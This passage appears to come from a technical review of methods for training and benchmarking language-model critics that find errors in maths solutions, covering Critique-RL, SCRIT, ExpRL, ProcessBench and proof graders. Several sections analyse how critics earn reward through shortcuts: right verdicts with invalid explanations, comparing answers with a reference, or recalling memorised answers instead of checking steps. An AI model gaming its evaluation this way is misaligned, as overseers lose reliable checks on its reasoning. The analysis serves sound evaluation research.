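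Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages of 500 steps. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for the right verdict. In the second, it earns the revision reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The table gives percentages on MATH for solvers and critics of two sizes:

| Critic | Revised accuracy, 3B | Verdict accuracy, 3B | Revised accuracy, 7B | Verdict accuracy, 7B |
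|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| CTRL (earlier method with revision-based reward) | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were 13.5 points more accurate than CTRL's, but the accuracy of the revised solutions was only 2.5 points higher. Detecting a wrong solution raises that accuracy only if the solver can then fix it.

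Including the verdict reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage, the smaller critic still reached 79.7% verdict accuracy and 47.6% revised accuracy. When they kept both stages but removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage, verdict accuracy was 77.7%.

Critique-RL and RefCritic both score a critic's verdict by whether it matches the correctness of the solution's final answer. Their verdict rewards, like Critic-CoT's filter, therefore give no credit for a valid objection to a solution whose final answer is correct.

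### Right verdicts with invalid critiques

A verdict reward is also noisy because it doesn't depend on whether the critic's reasons are correct. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting gave the right verdict on 73.3% of invalid proofs, but gave both the right verdict and a valid explanation on only 55.1%. Averaged over eleven models, the figures were 57.5% and 45.2%, so about a fifth of the correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation. A language model graded the explanations against expert annotations, and its grades agreed with human experts' 96.7% of the time.

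Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, attribute the problem to the small number of possible verdicts. They studied judges that critique two responses to a request and then choose the better one. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44.2% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter judge.

They found this mismatch to be rare when models solved mathematics problems, because a numerical answer is hard to guess. But a critic chooses between only two verdicts, even when it judges mathematics, so the results for judges are more relevant here. Requiring the critic to name the first error step would make guessing harder, since a ten-step solution has eleven possible conclusions: an error first occurs at one of the ten steps, or there is no error. This requirement would not catch a critic that names the right step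 for the wrong reason.

A judge may also skip the checking when it has something else to rely on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gpt-oss worked through the question itself when there was no agreement between participants to use. When it could see opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, it often took a shortcut, even when its verdict was right.

Verdict rewards can still help, as RefCritic's results show, because careful checking finds the right verdict more often than guessing. Suppose careful critiques are right 90% of the time and superficial ones 60%. Careful critiques then get a higher average reward, but training still reinforces many superficial ones. This advantage is smaller on solutions where a superficial reading usually gives the right verdict.

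One remedy is to reward the explanation too. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which trains a verifier to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies three rewards:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the output has the required form. R_score is 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's. R_meta is the meta-verifier's assessment of the explanation. A low R_meta lowers the whole reward, even when the verifier's score matches the expert's.

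With R_meta included, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same model supplied R_meta and measured this improvement, so some of it may reflect what that model accepts.

AdvancedMathBench trains a verifier with a similar reward, but compares each explanation with expert annotations. Most of the roughly 2,000 annotated proofs contained errors, which could have taught the verifier to reject proofs too often. The team therefore had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples. SCRIT's corrections could serve the same purpose if its data had too few correct solutions.

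Wang and colleagues give their judge a bonus when its choice is right and its main points overlap enough with a human's critique. The bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (Their table gives 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) In a test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 91.8% as sound or unsound when it compared them with a human critique, and 73.5% when it judged them directly. The judge can lose the bonus for raising a valid objection that the human missed.

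### Preferred and rejected critiques

A critic can also learn from pairs in which one critique is better than the other. Wang and colleagues list direct preference optimisation (DPO) among the established methods for training judges that write critiques. For an input x, a preferred critique c⁺ and a rejected critique c⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(f_θ(c⁺ | x) / f₀(c⁺ | x)) − log(f_θ(c⁻ | x) / f₀(c⁻ | x))]).

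Here f₀ is the model before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of c⁺ relative to c⁻, compared with f₀.

SCRIT discards critiques that fail its filter. If the contrastive critic wrote several critiques of each solution, one that passed (c⁺) could be paired with one that failed (c⁻). For solution A, c⁺ might explain the double counting in step 3, while c⁻ might approve all three steps and then reject the answer, 53. Imitation uses only c⁺, but training on the pair would also make the model less likely to write critiques like c⁻.

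The filter's mistakes would carry over into the pairs, though. A false objection can pass the filter if its correction is copied, while a correct diagnosis will probably fail if its correction contains an arithmetic slip. DPO would then train the model to prefer the false objection. Human rankings, like those McAleese and colleagues used for CriticGPT, avoid this problem but bring back the cost of human labour.

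### Scoring a solver's progress against a hidden reference

A reference solution can also show how much progress an unsuccessful attempt made. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a solver on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. An ordinary reward for right answers gives almost no signal on such problems because nearly every attempt scores zero. *ExpRL* instead has a fixed copy of the original model judge each attempt by comparing it with a reference that the solver never sees.

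The judge gives a grade from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a score from 0 to 1. In one version, the score covers the whole attempt. In the other, they divide the attempt into segments at its headings and score each prefix, meaning everything up to the end of that segment. If s_t is the score after segment t and s_T is the final score, the training signal for each segment is

A_t = s_t − s_{t−1} for every segment after the first, and A_1 = s_1 − s_T.

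For an attempt with four segments, this might give:

| Segment | Score so far | Calculation | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 | +0.50 |

Training makes the text of segments 2 and 4 more likely and that of segments 1 and 3 less likely. This makes sense for segment 3, which lowered the score, but the signal for segment 1 is odd because it falls as the attempt's final score rises. If the same attempt had ended with a score of 0, segment 1 would have received +0.25.

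The signals within each attempt also sum to zero. Apart from differences in segment length, an excellent attempt therefore gets no more total credit than a poor one, and an attempt with only one segment gets no signal. Xiang and colleagues centre the first segment this way to stop it from dominating training. Two other formulas gave similar results.

After this first stage, they trained every solver with an ordinary reward for right answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over four sets of competition problems:

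| First-stage training | After first stage (%) | After second stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | – |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 4.8 | 24.7 |
| Reward for right answers | 44.0 | 48.2 |
| Self-distillation with the reference | 41.8 | 48.8 |
| Judge's score for the whole attempt | 46.4 | 51.9 |
| Judge's score for each segment | 46.6 | 51.3 |

Using the references to score attempts worked better than imitating the references or using them as context for self-distillation. Scoring each segment was no better than scoring the whole attempt, so these results give little support to the idea that finer-grained credit helps.

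Xiang and colleagues attribute the collapse under imitation to the difference between human-written solutions and the model's own way of reasoning. SCRIT is less exposed to this problem because the model it trains also wrote the critiques.

The judge depended heavily on having the right reference. Xiang and colleagues measured its error rate as the average of the share of wrong solutions that scored 4 or 5 and the share of right solutions that scored 3 or less. On mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter judge had an error rate of 17.8% with the correct reference, 39.2% with none and 50.4% with a reference for another problem. A judge that rejected every solution would have an error rate of 50%. A 14-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the smaller one in each condition, so the larger model did not make up for a missing reference.

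This test counts a solution as right if its final answer is right, and the reference contains that answer, so the test can't show whether the judge recognises partial progress. Xiang and colleagues also compared prefix scores with how often the solver succeeded when it continued from each prefix. Wu and colleagues' value function estimates this success rate directly. The scores were noisy but broadly followed the success rate.

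It is also unclear whether the judge scored prefixes or single steps. The main text describes prefixes, but the prompt in the appendix instructs the judge to grade a single step and not to fill in earlier ones. If the judge graded steps separately, a rise in the score would mean only that one step looked better than the one before it.

Under the same prompt, a step that uses another approach earns credit only if it supports the reference's necessary intermediate claims. Solution B never states that there are 33 multiples of 3 or 20 multiples of 5, so it would probably score badly until its last step. A solver trained on such scores might count in blocks less often.

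### A signal for each token

Self-distillation can show where a solution goes wrong in even finer detail. Let q be the problem, k the extra context that only the teacher sees, and π the probability of a token. The signal for token w_t in the solver's own solution is

A_t = log π(w_t | q, k, w_<t) − log π(w_t | q, w_<t),

where w_<t stands for the tokens before it. The signal is positive if the context makes the token more likely. Suppose the solver gives the "53" in solution A a probability of 0.60, and a critique lowers it to 0.03. The signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0 with natural logarithms. If the critique raises the probability of the correct "33" from 0.90 to 0.95, the signal for that token is about +0.05.

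Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested which context works best for training a 1.7-billion-parameter solver. One version used a reference solution. Another used a step-aligned critique, which keeps the student's correct steps, replaces the first wrong one and continues in the student's notation. A third solver had no extra context and learned from a reward for right answers. Each solver attempted every test problem 12 times:

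| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Majority answer right (%) | At least one answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Reference solution as context | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Step-aligned critique as context | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

The evidence is thin because the test had only 30 problems and Kara and Ersoy reported each measure at the checkpoint where it was highest. The step-aligned critique produced 129 right answers out of 360, compared with 110 for the reference solution. In the last column, the two differ by one problem.

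The critic was also a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, and it saw both the reference solution and the student's. The critique may have worked better because it followed the student's steps, or because a stronger model wrote new help for each attempt. Having the same critic explain the reference solution without following the student's steps would help separate these explanations. The gap between rewarding right answers and the other two methods may come partly from the teacher's extended-thinking mode, which Qiu and Agarwal found could matter more than a reference.

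Kara and Ersoy also plotted the signal for individual solutions. With the reference as context, the signal was negative on tokens throughout a fully correct solution, because the reference expressed the same mathematics differently. In solution B, for example, a reference that uses subtraction might lower the probability of the word "block" from 0.40 to 0.10, for a signal of −1.4, even though the step is valid. With the step-aligned critique as context, the signal was positive on correct steps and sharply negative at the error.

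Negative signals on correct steps are partly unavoidable when the context is fixed before the student writes. Averaged over the tokens the student might write next, the signal equals

−KL(π(· | q, w_<t) ‖ π(· | q, k, w_<t)),

which is never above zero. A step-aligned critique can escape this limit because the critic writes it afterwards and includes the student's own words.

A negative average signal does no harm by itself. The update depends on how each token's signal compares with those of its alternatives, so if every possible next token had the same negative signal, the average update would be zero. The plots therefore show that the reference gives a less focused signal, but not how much it damages correct reasoning. The accuracy results are better evidence of that damage, even with only 30 problems.

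The signals also depended on how much of the solution the critique quoted. When the critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the wrong tokens received positive signals. When it stated that the solution was correct without quoting it, correct steps received negative signals. The best results came from copying the solution up to the error and then writing the corrected step. Kara and Ersoy suggest that induction heads cause this. These are parts of a language model that tend to continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the text.

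SCRIT's corrections already have this form, so a team could use them as context for training a solver. But a token may get a positive signal only because the teacher could copy it from that context, even if the step is invalid. If the critic mistakes a wrong step for a right one and copies it into its correction, training will reinforce the error.

The same formula could train a critic by comparing the probability of each token in its critique with and without the reference. Kara and Ersoy did not try this. If a subtraction reference made the contrastive critic more likely to call solution B's blocks wrong, the tokens in that false objection would receive a positive signal.

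## Measuring whether the trained critic finds errors

Tang and colleagues tested SCRIT's critic by giving it only the problem and the student solution. They measured critique-correction accuracy on RealCritic and error-identification F1 on ProcessBench and PRM800K.

### The three test sets

RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions to problems from eight datasets. Five are mathematical and have open-ended answers. The other three, ARC-Challenge, GPQA-diamond and MMLU-STEM, are multiple-choice and mostly scientific. An answer key determines which solutions and corrections count as right, and the individual steps have no labels.

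Tang and colleagues chose RealCritic's solutions to be hard to judge. They removed problems that all their models solved, and took wrong solutions from the strongest model that failed. In one wrong solution, a 72-billion-parameter maths model calculates the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three coin tosses. It also counts the outcomes with exactly two heads and gets 7/8 instead of 1/2. They took right solutions from the weakest model that succeeded, because weak models often reach the right answer through vague or wrong steps. The score ignores those steps, so a critic that approves them scores as well as one that repairs them.

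The critic is tested on three sets of solutions: a balanced mix of right and wrong ones, a separate set of wrong ones, and a set written by the untrained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A critic that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50% on the balanced mix and 0% on the wrong ones.

At least three experts marked the first error in each ProcessBench solution, and the organisers added a fourth or fifth expert until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that they kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%. Of the 2,221 flawed solutions in the final set, 521 have a correct final answer, and RealCritic can't measure errors of this kind.

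PRM800K contains human judgements of the steps in one model's solutions to MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, point out that the wrong solutions in PRM800K's second test set stop at the first error. Tang and colleagues used this set to evaluate SCRIT, so their critic was given no steps after the first error that might have revealed it.

### Two changes to the scoring

On ProcessBench, a critic normally gets credit for a flawed solution if it identifies the exact step that experts marked. Tang and colleagues changed this rule in two ways.

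They also required a correction that reaches the right answer. This rules out critiques that name the right step for the wrong reason, as the critique of the handshake problem did.

The other change makes the scoring more lenient by also accepting a step next to the one the experts marked. Tang and colleagues cite a remainder problem in which the student identifies a wrong pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4. Either step could reasonably count as the error. The experts' disagreements support some leniency, although discarding the most disputed solutions had already removed many such cases.

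The tolerance can also reward false objections. In solution A to the counting problem, where the error is in step 3, a critic that called step 2 wrong and still reached 47 would get full credit. The tolerance also makes lucky guesses more likely. In a seven-step solution where the error is equally likely to be in any step, a random guess is exactly right 14% of the time and within one step 39% of the time. Requiring a right correction removes many lucky guesses on hard problems, but far fewer on problems the critic can easily solve.

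Together, the changes lower the scores. Untrained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averages 61.2 on ProcessBench under standard scoring and 41.3 under SCRIT's scoring. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini drops from 87.9 to 65.2. The drop is much larger on hard problems. On GSM8K, o1-mini goes from 93.2 to 88.0, but on the harder Omni-MATH it goes from 82.4 to 38.6. A critic gets no credit for locating an error that it can't correct, so SCRIT's F1 also measures how well the critic solves problems.

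These scores therefore can't be compared with standard ones. *RefCritic* lists a score of 50.0 for SCRIT next to its own much higher scores, but 50.0 is almost exactly the average of SCRIT's four ProcessBench results under the altered scoring, so the comparison probably makes SCRIT look worse than it is.

### Critique-correction accuracy

The table gives the percentage of corrections that reached the right answer, averaged over RealCritic's eight datasets. The last column shows SCRIT's gain with MMLU-STEM excluded.

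| Solutions | Untrained | SCRIT | o1-mini | Gain | Gain without MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Balanced | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Untrained model's own | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Overall accuracy, the average of the three rows, rose from 53.0% to 58.3%. Without MMLU-STEM, the overall gain shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.5. The 1.8-point gain on the balanced mix is about 32 solutions out of 1,801, which could easily be noise. Almost no gain remains on the untrained model's own solutions.

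MMLU-STEM is worth examining separately because models critiqued its solutions poorly in RealCritic's original tests. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 70.9% of the questions correctly by itself. When it critiqued a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, only 41.4% of its corrections were right, which is worse than returning every solution unchanged. All six models tested also lost between 9 and 36 points of accuracy on MMLU-STEM when they reviewed their own answers.

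The models had just answered many of the same questions correctly, which doesn't fit well with RealCritic's explanation that specialised subjects need more expertise. The critique prompt may have made them misread the answer options or give their answers in the wrong form. SCRIT's critic scored 64.7% on the balanced mix for MMLU-STEM, up from 42.1%, so training may have fixed a problem of this kind, which would be useful but isn't the same as finding more errors.

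On the model's own solutions, critiquing with SCRIT's critic was also slightly worse than no critique at all. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 64.0% of RealCritic's problems before any critique. Accuracy fell to 61.7% when the model critiqued its own solutions, and to 62.9% when SCRIT's critic did. No critique is still slightly better when MMLU-STEM is excluded.

### Finding errors or rejecting more often

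When every solution is wrong, a critic isn't penalized for rejecting too readily, because there are no correct solutions for it to reject. SCRIT's large gain on wrong solutions could therefore mean that its critic finds more errors, that it rejects solutions more readily, or both.

The balanced results allow a rough check of accuracy on right solutions. If the wrong half of the balanced mix is as difficult as the separate set of wrong solutions, accuracy on the right half is twice the balanced accuracy minus the accuracy on wrong solutions. Without MMLU-STEM, this gives 2 × 59.9 − 41.5 = 78.3% for the untrained model and 2 × 61.7 − 49.9 = 73.5% for SCRIT's critic. Training raised accuracy on wrong solutions by 8.4 points but, by this estimate, lowered it on right ones by 4.8.

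The two sets contain different wrong solutions, so the estimate could be off by several points. But it agrees well with the results on the model's own solutions, about 37% of which were wrong before critique. The expected gain on those solutions is 0.37 × 8.4 − 0.63 × 4.8 = 0.1 points, and the actual gain was 0.2.

If these figures are about right, training the critic helps only when more than about 36% of the solutions are wrong. For a solver that gets 90% of problems right, replacing the untrained critic with SCRIT's would lower accuracy by 3.5 points.

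The pattern is clearest on GPQA, where SCRIT's critic corrected 25.3% of the wrong solutions, up from 16.3% before training. But on the balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, it reached the right answer only 29.5% of the time, slightly less than the untrained model's 31.1% and far below the 50% it would have scored by leaving every solution unchanged.

Some shift towards rejecting solutions is still reasonable, because the untrained model accepts too many. Under standard scoring on OlympiadBench, it accepts 92.6% of sound solutions but locates only 38.7% of errors, for an F1 of 54.6. If it accepted 10 percentage points fewer sound solutions and located 10 points more errors, its F1 would rise by 6.7 points to 61.3, while the average of the two accuracies would stay the same.

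A higher F1 is still useful evidence, since rejecting a flawed solution earns credit only if the critic also names a nearby step and repairs it. But F1 alone can't show how many sound solutions the critic now rejects. Reporting accuracy on flawed and sound solutions separately, as Zheng and colleagues do, would show this. RealCritic similarly tracks how many wrong solutions each model corrects and how many correct ones it spoils. For SCRIT, Tang and colleagues report only the combined scores.

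### Locating errors

Under SCRIT's scoring, F1 rose on every test set:

| Test set | Untrained | SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 23.7 | 24.6 | 34.0 |
| GSM8K (ProcessBench) | 68.9 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| MATH (ProcessBench) | 50.9 | 60.0 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench (ProcessBench) | 25.5 | 32.5 | 53.0 |
| Omni-MATH (ProcessBench) | 20.0 | 27.8 | 38.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The gains on ProcessBench are fairly even, at 7.0 to 11.3 points, so they don't depend on one unusual dataset. This makes them more convincing than the gains on RealCritic. SCRIT's critic nearly matched o1-mini at correcting wrong solutions, but was 13.9 points behind on F1. Both measures require the critic to repair solutions, so the larger gap on F1 probably comes from locating errors or accepting sound solutions.

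SCRIT barely changed the critic's score on PRM800K. PRM800K's problems come from MATH, as do those in the ProcessBench subset where SCRIT gained 9.1 points, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. The trained critic may use what comes after an error, such as an implausible final answer, to trace the mistake back, and a solution that stops at the error lacks that evidence. The critic was also trained only on finished solutions, so it may handle unfinished ones poorly. PRM800K is difficult for o1-mini too, which scored 34.0 there and 81.1 on the MATH subset of ProcessBench, so the set may be unusually hard or its scoring unusually strict. Cutting ProcessBench solutions off at the marked error and testing the critic again would show how much the later steps matter.

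### More data, larger models and repeated rounds

More training data improved both measures, but at different rates. The first 10,000 critiques raised critique-correction accuracy by 3.8 points and F1 by 2.4. The next 160,000 raised accuracy by another 1.5 points and F1 by another 4.9, to 45.1%. A team that mainly wants corrected answers could therefore stop early, while one that wants to know where solutions go wrong would benefit from the full set.

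Larger critics also did better after training:

| Trained critic | Critique-correction accuracy (%) | Error-identification F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.7 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 56.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Much of the difference between model sizes has little to do with SCRIT. Without any critic training, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 32.6 on ProcessBench under standard scoring and the 72-billion-parameter model scores 61.2. Tang and colleagues give pre-training scores only for the two largest models, so the table can't show whether SCRIT helps small models. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points in accuracy, about half as much as the 72-billion-parameter model, but after training it scored higher than the untrained 72-billion-parameter model on both measures.

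Tang and colleagues also repeated the process twice. Each time, the latest critic wrote and filtered new critiques, then trained on them. Both measures improved in the second and third rounds. The researchers conclude that a better critic writes better training data.

However, each round also adds another pass of training, which might help even if the new critiques are no better. A fairer test would give the first-round critic a second pass on fresh critiques from the original model. Repeated rounds could also reinforce a bias, because the same model writes the critiques and decides which corrections pass. Measuring accuracy separately on right and wrong solutions in each round would show whether the critic is rejecting too many correct solutions.

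### Transfer between maths and science

SCRIT's critic trained mainly on mathematics, but it improved more on science. On balanced solutions, its average over the three multiple-choice datasets rose from 52.8% to 61.4%. Its average over the five mathematical ones rose from 60.6% to 62.5%. (The paper's comparison of subjects puts the trained critic's mathematical score at 64.5%, but its results for the individual datasets average 62.5%, which also fits the overall score of 62.1%.)

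Nearly all of the gain on the science benchmarks comes from MMLU-STEM. Scores rose by 4.9 points on ARC-Challenge and fell by 1.6 on GPQA, an average gain of about 1.7 points. This is weak evidence that training on mathematics taught the critic to find scientific errors.

The researchers then trained another critic on 10,000 critiques of solutions to science problems. It scored 67.4% on the scientific datasets and 61.8% on the mathematical ones, where it was less than a percentage point behind the critic trained on 170,000 mathematical critiques. Overall, it did better than that critic, scoring 63.9% to 62.1%.

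This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a critic learns subject-specific ways of finding errors. Perhaps a critic mostly learns general habits from either set of critiques, such as checking each step and stating a clear answer. The science problems may also have been better suited to the multiple-choice tests. Tang and colleagues don't break the science critic's results down by dataset or give its F1, so its gain could again come mainly from MMLU-STEM.

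### Benchmark scores in 2026

Tang and colleagues chose o1-mini because it was among the best critics available when they began. It stopped being a frontier model long ago, but the scores of many specially trained critics are still modest compared with its standard ProcessBench score of 87.9.

*ScalePRM* had a 32-billion-parameter model judge each solution 16 times, took the majority verdict on each step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on judgements that matched those verdicts. The trained model scored 67.5. Training on a single judgement per solution gave 63.9, or 66.4 if the judge also had the correct answer. The 1.1-point difference between repeated judging and using the answer is too small to settle which is better, but it suggests that a team without answer keys can get similar results by using more compute.

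Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, go further and use no answer keys or labelled steps. A process reward model gives each step a score without writing a critique. To estimate how likely an error is at step j, they label the earlier steps "+" and step j "−", and calculate

S(j) = log p_j⁻ + Σ_{t<j} log p_t⁺,

where p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ are the probabilities that a language model gives to the two labels after step t. They score several solutions together, so that each provides context for the next, and train the reward model to favour positions with high scores. The joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution had the same label, so they added a correction for this. On ProcessBench, the trained model located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same base model scoring solutions one at a time. The largest gains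 were on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

Labelled steps still seem valuable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on an ordinary supervised reward model by 9.2% on ProcessBench, but the best overall result in the paper's comparison came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level supervision.

Even standard ProcessBench scores depend on how researchers run the test. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, scored 71.5 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight critiques. With one critique, written by always choosing the most probable next token, it averaged 49.1. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same change lowered the score only from 61.2 to 58.5.

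For models that output numerical scores, researchers also have to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows ProcessBench in choosing the one that works best on GSM8K, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses MATH. The choice of threshold probably matters less than voting. When Zheng and colleagues used the best threshold for each subset, the F1 of two reward models rose by at most about four points.

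*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses ProcessBench, MR-Ben and PRMBench. It scores MR-Ben with the same F1 as ProcessBench. PRMBench takes the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for flawed solutions and one for sound ones, which lowers a critic's score less than ProcessBench's F1 does when the critic does well on only one kind of solution.

ProcessBench is now more useful for testing small critics than the strongest ones, because o1-mini's score already left little room for improvement. Newer tests are harder, and even frontier models miss many of the errors in *AdvancedMathBench* and in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected.

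## How a critic comes to match the reference instead of judging

A critic can reach the right verdict on solution A to the counting problem by finding that 33 + 20 counts the multiples of 15 twice. It can also reach that verdict just by comparing the solution's answer with the correct one, 47, without judging the student's reasoning.

The model that writes SCRIT's training critiques can match the student solution against the reference in its prompt. The trained critic has no reference, but it can still compare the student solution with a substitute, such as its own answer, the usual method for that kind of problem, or a memorized answer.

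### With the reference in view

The easiest way to match a reference is to compare final answers. If the answer key is right and the problem has only one answer, this never rejects a sound solution and catches every wrong answer. But it misses faulty reasoning behind right answers and doesn't locate errors. A critic that rejects solution A because of its final answer still has to name a faulty step, so it may pick one that merely looks weak. It could, for example, write a convincing explanation of why step 1 is wrong for not listing the multiples of 3.

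A critic can also locate errors by comparing a solution's route with the reference's. If a student follows the reference but subtracts 7 instead of 6, the first line that differs from the reference is also the first error, and a critic can find it without knowing why 6 is right. The method fails on solution B, which is correct but differs from the reference almost everywhere because it counts in blocks of 15.

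Route comparison works better when the task leaves less freedom. A proper Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution, so any cell that differs from the solved grid is wrong, and comparing cells works as well as judging them. Most maths problems also have only one correct final answer, but correct steps can differ from those in the reference.

### Without the reference

A trained critic can solve the problem itself and use its own answer as the answer key. This works whenever it solves the problem correctly. If it fails to account for the overlap, it will approve solution A and reject solution B. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that models often share mistakes with other models in their family.

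Such a critic can score well without checking any steps. Suppose it solves every problem correctly, and that each flawed solution has five steps and a wrong answer, with the error equally likely to be in any step. Whenever a solution's answer differs from its own, the critic blames step 3 and offers its own solution as the correction. SCRIT's scoring also accepts a step next to the one with the error, so this critic gets credit for 60% of the flawed solutions and all of the sound ones, for an F1 of 75. Under standard ProcessBench scoring, its F1 would be 33. SCRIT's critic scored 80.2 on GSM8K, its easiest test set. That score is weak evidence that it checked the steps, though it may well have done so.

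Re-solving part of a problem, such as recounting the multiples of 3, is often a valid way to check a step. But the critic is matching instead of judging if it solves the whole problem by subtraction and then objects to the 42 in solution B because its own solution contains no 42.

A critic may also favour the usual method. If its training critiques penalised departures from the reference, it learns to object to each method about as often as those critiques did on average, so it will object most often to methods that few references use. This bias raises average accuracy if unfamiliar steps are wrong more often than familiar ones. But it fails on sound, original solutions, and it can miss errors in familiar-looking ones such as Solution A, which resembles the usual method with one piece missing.

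Finally, a critic may compare a solution with an answer it remembers from earlier training. This works for published problems but fails on new or altered ones. If the counting problem runs to 110 instead of 100, the answer is 36 + 22 − 7 = 51, and a critic that remembers 47 will reject a correct solution. SCRIT's training and test problems both come partly from GSM8K and MATH, which date from 2021, so memory could help its critic on those problems.

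There is some evidence of memorisation in solvers. Ma and colleagues collected olympiad proofs from three models and found that the models scored lower on problems released after their knowledge cutoffs. But the newer problems may have been harder, and a model that remembers a proof might not use it when it criticises someone else's.

The table compares these shortcuts with real checking. The last column is the invalid solution that gets 46.67 and rounds it to 47.

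| How the critic decides | Solution A (53, wrong) | Solution B (47, valid) | Rounding (47, invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares answers with the reference | Rejects, step uncertain | Approves | Approves |
| Compares routes with the reference | Rejects at step 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Solves again correctly and compares answers | Rejects, step uncertain | Approves | Approves |
| Solves again, forgetting the overlap | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
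| Favours the usual method | May approve | Rejects | Rejects |
| Remembers the answer | Rejects, step uncertain | Approves | Approves |
| Checks each step | Rejects at step 3 | Approves | Rejects |

### What studies of critics have found

Only a few results come from critics themselves, and nearly all of them concern critics that can see a reference. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved every step and then rejected the answer, which is the plainest form of answer comparison. They give examples but not a rate. Yeadon and colleagues' physics graders often followed false reference solutions, so a reference can override a model's own judgement of an answer.

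No SCRIT experiment shows which shortcuts, if any, the trained critic uses when it no longer has the reference solution. It might re-solve the problem, favour common methods or recall answers, but these possibilities are inferences, mostly from research on solvers and graders.

Qiu and Agarwal come closest to testing whether a reference helps a model judge steps when it can't compare final answers. They made 200 pairs of partial solutions for each of three small models. Each pair came from a single attempt, cut off once before the first error and once just after it. Two stronger models had marked the errors.

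Even with the reference, the models classified both halves correctly in only 6.5–13.0% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each half. The reference reliably raised overall accuracy only for the smallest model, by 5.75 points, and that model still did worse than it would have by approving everything. Unreadable responses explain some of these poor results. SCRIT's critic may do better because it is much larger and reviews finished solutions.

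### Proof graders

Graders resemble critics because they also read a student's work and look for errors, but their output is usually a mark. With a reference solution, they agree more closely with human experts. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this is largely because they become less generous. The table gives the average amount by which each model's marks exceeded the experts', on a scale from 0 to 7:

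| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Without the reference, all six graders gave marks that were too high. Most of the proofs were incomplete or wrong, since even the best solver scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. The graders were therefore mostly giving too much credit to faulty proofs that read well, and all six did this less when they had the reference.

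A grader could get the same benefit just by lowering every mark, but the references also helped the graders rank the proofs more accurately. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, rose for every grader. It rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.44 to 0.48 for o3.

Better ranking also helps select better proofs. Ma and colleagues' best grader, which used references and schemes, chose one of 16 proofs for each problem, and its choices averaged 4.14 points. The choices of a grader that only labelled proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48, and choices based on the experts' marks averaged 4.62.

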